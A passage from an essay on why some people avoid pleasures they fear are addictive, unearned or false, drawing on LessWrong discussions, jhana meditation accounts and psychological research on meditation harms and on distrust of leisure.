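Three days before that essay, a LessWrong user called keltan posted a more urgent one, *GTFO social media before you can't*. It tells the story of Miro, who joins a video platform to learn a trick for a racing game. People start filling the platform with AI-made videos, and later an AI system takes over improving the algorithms that choose what he sees. He ends up watching almost all day, irritable and out of touch with his friends, and never seriously considers leaving. Unlike most imaginary wireheads, he isn't enjoying himself. keltan means the title literally, and has started downloading whole YouTube channels to prepare for going offline.

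One reader thought Miro's fate fell well short of the warning. He ends up chronically miserable, as many people have been throughout history, but he doesn't die or go mad, and in exchange social media gives people news, niche discussions and contact with lost friends. This reader compared social media to a city, where residents have to learn to avoid dangers but find good things they can't get elsewhere. Another reader said Miro was a zombie from the start, and that anyone can see where such habits lead and turn away at the beginning, as this reader routinely did with interesting posts.

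keltan agreed that social media had done a lot of good, and gave the example of gay students who are safer at school than they were in the 2010s. But a city whose conveniences came with loneliness, a job he disliked and a neglected body wouldn't be worth living in, and keltan would rather move out.

These posts and comments are individual statements, mostly from people with a strong interest in the subject. They show that some LessWrong readers avoid games, apps or the internet because they fear losing control, and they describe the reasoning in some detail. They don't show how common this is, even within the rationalist community, or whether the people who avoid these things would have lost control of them.

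## Avoiding pleasure that seems unearned or false

A pleasure can make someone uneasy even if she could give it up at any time. Suppose a breathing exercise fills her with joy for ten minutes, leaves no craving, and stops when the phone rings. She has little reason to fear losing control, but she might still avoid the exercise because nothing good has happened to make her joyful.

This unease mixes two complaints. A pleasure is *unearned* if the person did nothing to bring about what she enjoys, like a fine view from a train window. It is *false* if it depends on a belief that isn't true, like an author's pride in a glowing review that her husband secretly wrote. A pleasure can have one fault without the other, since enjoying the view requires no false belief and the author may have worked hard on her book.

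### The button on the chest

The cognitive scientist Jim Davies, in *Controlling Pleasure* (2008), gives the example of raking a lawn. The person raking changes the world, notices that the job is finished, and feels pleasure, which makes them more likely to rake again. The noticing and the pleasure both happen in the brain, so something other than raking could produce them while the leaves are still on the lawn.

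Davies finds it startling that people can raise a hand at will but can't give themselves a surge of pleasure. He thinks evolution is responsible, because anyone with that power would have done little else. He imagines having a button on his chest that delivers enormous pleasure, and says he would refuse it because it doesn't fit his values.

Davies has a milder form of the same worry about meditation and fiction. Meditators may be rewiring their brains to get more control over pleasure, though they accomplish nothing while they sit. A film gives pleasure by tricking the parts of the brain that can't distinguish it from real life. Davies wants to get pleasure from making the world better and to watch how much he gets from tricking his mind, but he doesn't propose to give up novels.

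The reasoning behind this worry has three steps:

1. A person's feelings are evidence of how well things are going for her.
2. If she induces a good feeling directly, the evidence is misleading, because nothing has improved.
3. If she trusts the feeling, she will neglect things that need her attention.

She would be like the office robot with a capped sensor, except that she would have placed the cap herself and could know it was there.

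### How much feelings reveal

Feelings are often good evidence. Someone who feels lonely every weekend has probably learned something about her life. But pleasure is only loosely related to what people value. Davies lists food, sex, warmth and companionship among the things evolution made pleasant. It made them pleasant because they helped our ancestors reproduce. A woman who wants to make the world better may enjoy a hot bath more than a donation that saves a stranger's life. If she distrusts the pleasure of meditation because it is poor evidence of success, she should distrust the pleasure of the bath too.

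People's moods also start from different levels, so a good mood may not show that things are going well. The magazine Asterisk reports that Nick Cammarata, an AI researcher, was so cheerful as a child that others at school bullied him for it until he learned to act depressed.

Low moods can be just as misleading. A depressed scientist may feel that her work is worthless when its quality hasn't changed. Someone who discounts good moods that have no cause, but not bad ones, will come to see her life as worse than it is.

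### When an induced feeling misleads

A pleasure that isn't about anything can't be false. If a woman knows her joy came from a breathing exercise, she needn't take it as evidence that her career is going well, just as she wouldn't diagnose a fever from a thermometer she had held over a kettle.

Knowing the cause may still not prevent mistakes. Suppose she rates her evenings from 0 to 10 and uses the ratings to choose between two jobs. Her present job leaves her at 3, and the other would leave her at 6. Meditating adds 4 points.

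| When she meditates | Present job | Other job |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 6 |
| Every evening | 7 | 10 |
| Only after an evening below 5 | 7 | 6 |

The better job stays ahead by 3 points if she meditates every evening, but the worse job comes out ahead if she meditates only when she feels bad. Regular meditation can also mislead her if, instead of comparing jobs, she resolves to leave any job that keeps her below 5. A low mood that took 4 points off the better job would mislead her in a similar way.

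So the third step of the argument depends on when she induces the pleasure and how she makes decisions. She could also subtract the 4 points if she knew how large the effect was. The dispute over jhana provides some evidence of what people do in practice.

### Bliss on demand

Jhanas are states of deep concentration from the Buddhist tradition, usually counted as eight. The meditator concentrates on a pleasant sensation until feeling good becomes pleasant in itself and the pleasure builds. The first jhana is euphoric and the next three are progressively calmer. Asterisk reports that many Buddhist teachers in the twentieth-century Vipassana movement discouraged jhana as a hedonistic distraction from liberation.

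In October 2022 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander discussed Cammarata's experiences on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Cammarata had described jhana as far better than amazing sex, available on demand and free of side effects. Yet he kept a normal job and social life, and often forgot that jhana was an option. Alexander saw this as an extreme case of liking without wanting. He asked readers to imagine a town with free, wonderful food, sex, music and company, and to say how many minutes away it would have to be before they went less than once a week.

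If Cammarata is right, jhana brings joy without compulsion. That would make it almost the reverse of what happened to the rat, which pressed its lever thousands of times whether or not it enjoyed the current. Fear of addiction would then be no reason to avoid jhana, though one could still object that the joy is empty.

Many readers didn't believe him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, Alexander counted 21 people who said they had experienced jhana and 7 who were fairly sure it wasn't real as described. One doubter pointed out that thousands of people also claim to speak to the dead. Another thought self-reports were basically worthless, especially from people with something to sell. Alexander replied that we believe people who report migraines, or bliss on the drug MDMA, and that intense pleasure from meditation doesn't break any law of physics.

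That is a good reason to believe that some meditators feel intense pleasure, but a weaker reason to believe that jhana has no side effects, because a meditator might not notice that she has become careless at work. The comments also don't show how common such pleasure is. Benjamin Todd, whose teachers told him he had reached jhana, found it just "kinda nice". Another commenter thought he had reached the first jhana, but found that career progress improved his mood more consistently.

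Readers who accepted that the bliss was real disagreed about its value. One called it worthless to be immersed in bliss while ignoring other people's suffering. A hedonic utilitarian suggested that these meditators might be immoral not to spend much more time in jhana, unless their work did enough good to make up for it. Alexander compared jhana to an excellent new restaurant, which he would be happy to visit as long as it didn't take over his life.

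### Why meditators leave the state

In *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, the writer Sasha Chapin says he can reliably reach the fifth jhana. The jhanas were the core of his meditation for two months, but he then lost interest and now returns to them once or twice a month.

His explanation is that people have many connected motives, including security, food, purpose and the approval of others. Satisfying these motives usually brings pleasure, but pleasure alone is no substitute for satisfying them, just as sugar cubes are no substitute for apple pie. Addictive drugs can satisfy several of these motives at once, although badly. Alcohol comes with company, calories and sometimes the status of an expensive cocktail, whereas a person in jhana is usually doing nothing else. A friend of Chapin's cut down on alcohol after drinking some beers alone in a brightly lit room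 and noticing how little he enjoyed them.

Cammarata told Asterisk that he rarely practises jhana any more, and compared it to water, which stops being interesting once you have drunk enough. The magazine's reporter went on a retreat and reached the first jhana in her first hour of practice. Within two days it was too much for her, and she was slipping into it involuntarily. By the next day it was pleasant again but no longer very interesting.

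These accounts are evidence against the idea that anyone who found a false reward would pursue it forever. Chapin evidently still noticed that he was missing other things. But someone who had happily withdrawn from the world would be less likely to write about it. A meditator interviewed for *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* (2024) said that of course you don't want to leave such a pleasant state.

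Jhana's effect on people's work is also harder to determine. Cammarata has said that he became far more productive, but a LessWrong commenter who looked at his published research saw no change, which is weak evidence against a large effect in either direction.

### Joy that has to be earned

In May 2024 a member of LessWrong took an online retreat with Jhourney, a company that teaches jhana to beginners. A friend paid the fee so the two of them could investigate whether jhana was worth learning and whether it made people less engaged with the world. The participant meditated for one to four hours a day over ten days. Most of the time the meditation felt like a weaker version of a warm bath and took more effort.

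One obstacle for the participant was that pleasant feelings produced by meditation seemed false. Some deep part of the participant believed that positive emotions should respond to real things, such as what one has done or something beautiful in the world. The participant also found what they called a Protestant work ethic, a sense that unearned happiness was cheating. By this reasoning, if people could feel good without doing anything, they would have no need to act, and life would stagnate.

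The participant argued back that happiness didn't have to be a transaction, and that feeling bad made it harder to act. Soon afterwards the participant briefly felt enormous joy, which may have been the start of the first jhana, but then the bell rang.

A reader replied that most people raised in a Christian or Western culture feel guilty about joy they haven't earned, and urged the participant not to explain the experience away. The participant agreed that the attitude was common but said the retreat had provided no way to unlearn or disprove it, and wasn't convinced that it was worth trying.

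Chapin had a similar experience but judged it differently. He says he became able to reach jhana by getting over his self-hatred, including the belief that he didn't deserve pleasure. He and the retreat participant may both be right about themselves, because believing that one doesn't deserve pleasure is different from wanting one's joy to be about something, even though both get in the way of meditation.

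The question about engagement with the world remained open. A facilitator said that being able to summon great happiness raises doubts about whether happiness is worth pursuing, and can do strange things to a person's motivation. He also said that he meditated constantly and had no life or hobbies. The participant pointed out that he might have given up a full life or escaped a miserable one. nelhage's (2026) account of a Jhourney retreat is more favourable. After three uneventful days, nelhage finished the retreat less reactive and with more joy and calm than in years. Somebody worried about false signals would want to know whether being less reactive also meant missing things that deserved a reaction.

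### Two meanings of wireheading in meditation

The best evidence that meditation can make feelings misleading concerns a different condition, a lasting change in consciousness of the kind some traditions call enlightenment. Jeffery Martin interviewed people who claimed to have undergone such a change. One man had lost his father and then his sister within a week, and said he felt deeply peaceful. But his girlfriend told Martin's colleague that he was sleeping badly, had lost his appetite and was much tenser than usual. Other people believed they had become more aware of their bodies, but yoga sessions suggested they were much less aware than they thought. Some of those furthest along had serious memory problems, yet almost everyone described the change as positive.

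A LessWrong commenter summed this up as "This is not enlightenment, it is wireheading." The grieving man fits the second step of the argument well, because his sense of peace was poor evidence of how he was coping. But these are a few striking cases, and they concern a lasting change rather than a state that ends with the session. They also don't show that the grieving man made worse decisions. Another commenter found that Martin's popular writing describes the same condition in glowing terms.

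Another LessWrong member explained that "wireheading" has two meanings in these discussions. It usually means meditating so heavily that one numbs oneself into a "potato". The LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala, however, used it for a consequence of craving. In that sense, the ordinary pursuit of pleasant feelings looks like wireheading, and meditation may cure it rather than cause it.

A sceptical reader asked why someone without craving would take a rotting tooth to the dentist, and the answer was that otherwise the tooth would rot. Someone can prefer healthy teeth without being miserable about unhealthy ones, just as a diner can slightly prefer one dish and be content with another. This is a good reply to the third step of the argument, because a person who acts on what she knows about the tooth doesn't need to feel bad first. Similarly, the robot that judges plans by the state of the floor doesn't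 need an accurate reward. But people often put off going to the dentist until a tooth hurts, so the reply works only for someone who will act without the pain.

### Research on jhana and on harm

Most early brain studies of jhana had a single subject. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned 20 people and compared jhana with counting and memory tasks. Activity changed consistently across the eight states, falling in regions at the front of the brain and rising in sensory regions towards the back. Fabus, Zerfas and colleagues (2026), in *Electroencephalogram recordings in Jhana states*, have since released an open dataset, though two of the researchers founded Jhourney. Such recordings can support the claim that jhana is a distinct state, but they don't measure whether people who practise it neglect their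 lives.

Most research on harm covers meditation in general. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (2026) cites estimates that 31% to 58% of meditators have had intense, unpleasant experiences, and that about 9% have had trouble functioning as a result. These figures come from surveys taken at a single point in time, which can't show that meditation caused the problems. A review, *Meditation-related psychological adverse effects, challenging, unpleasant, and negative experiences*, associates intensive or advanced practice with more such problems, but notes that estimates vary widely because researchers define these problems differently.

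Two studies with comparison groups are more reassuring, though neither was about jhana. *The Effects of Intensive Mindfulness Meditation Training on Mental Health* (2025) compared 89 people who had signed up for six-day retreats with 46 matched people who had not, and found that mental health deteriorated no more often in the retreat group. *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* (Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues, 2026) found that five or ten minutes of meditation was no more distressing than ordinary internet use.

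A risk of anxiety or trouble functioning is a good reason for caution. The argument from false signals is about a different risk, that people will feel content when they shouldn't.

### People who distrust enjoyment

Psychologists have measured some related attitudes with fear of happiness scales. The most widely used, by Mohsen Joshanloo, has five statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "Having lots of joy and fun causes bad things to happen", as quoted in *Mediating Role of Resilience in the Relationships Between Fear of Happiness* (2019). Another, reported in *Psychological flexibility as a predictor of fear of happiness in young adults* (2026), is about avoiding too much joy because sadness usually follows. *Psychometric properties of the Arabic Fear of Happiness Scale* (2026) describes an older nine-item scale by Paul Gilbert and lists more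 than a dozen countries where researchers have tested Joshanloo's.

Somebody who fears wireheading might score low. She could strongly agree that "Excessive joy has some bad consequences", because she thinks it would distort her judgement, but strongly disagree with the other four statements. Her total would be $7+4\times 1=11$ out of 35. She doesn't expect joy to bring misfortune. Part of her worry is that the joy might continue while things went wrong.

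Research on leisure comes closer to Davies's concern with productivity. Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021), in *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Time spent on leisure activities is often wasted time". Among 302 people who had celebrated Halloween, the more strongly people agreed, the less they enjoyed parties and haunted houses. The belief made no clear difference to how much they enjoyed activities with a further purpose, such as taking children trick-or-treating.

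In a second study, of 199 students, those who held the belief more strongly tended to enjoy things like television and seeing friends slightly less (a correlation of −0.16). The belief was more strongly correlated with depression (0.33) and anxiety (0.39). These correlations don't show which came first, and depression could easily make leisure seem pointless.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause. Tonietto and colleagues gave 458 students one of four fake newspaper articles, then showed all of them the same funny cat video.

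| Subject of the article | Average enjoyment of the video, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Leisure is wasteful | 55.1 |
| Leisure is unproductive | 53.9 |
| Leisure is productive | 63.0 |
| Coffee makers | 63.8 |

Some differences between pairs of groups fell just short of statistical significance. But another experiment with 351 students found a similar drop, from 67.1 to 59.2, even when the article praised leisure for being wasteful. Reading that leisure is productive didn't increase enjoyment.

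None of this research measures fear of wireheading. Nobody asked the students whether their pleasure was false or whether they avoided it for that reason. The cat videos are still relevant to the first step of the argument. The students saw the same video, so differences in their enjoyment reflected what they had just read rather than how good the video was. A person who decides that her pleasures are worthless may enjoy them less and then take the lack of enjoyment as proof that she was right.

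### Enjoyment that serves a purpose, and enjoyment that doesn't

Ohio State University's *Think leisure is a waste* suggests that people who see leisure as wasteful connect each leisure activity to a long-term goal. Davies could defend reading novels this way, because somebody who never rests will eventually do worse work. But this defence would justify only as much reading as his work required. One of his readers asked what the point of all the usefulness was, if not to be happy.

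A LessWrong post called *Natural wireheadings* rejects the demand for a purpose. It is a formal request that anyone who might one day build a benevolent AI keep certain simple pleasures available in the resulting utopia, including dancing, resting when tired, laughing with others and scratching an itch. The post calls these pleasures wireheadings, but they don't fit the argument from false signals. A tired person who enjoys lying down really is tired and resting, and she doesn't mistake the pleasure for an achievement.

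The person who made the request explained that they valued the activities as well as the pleasure. Another member imagined being alone in the universe after finishing a theory of everything, with a choice of two buttons. One would replay the thirty seconds of ecstasy at the discovery for five minutes, and the other would show mildly amusing cat videos. A reader who favoured wireheading chose the ecstasy at once, arguing that people pursue rewards and that activities are just ways to get them.

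This reader later withdrew their support for wireheading until they understood the matter better. Suppose a program lists its options, rates each one, and picks the one with the highest rating. The part that picks responds only to the numbers, so it would accept a fake option that had the maximum rating. But the part that rates the options responds to what they are, and the reader could no longer see why the part that picks should count as the whole agent. On this view, somebody who rates an evening of dancing highly may simply care about dancing.
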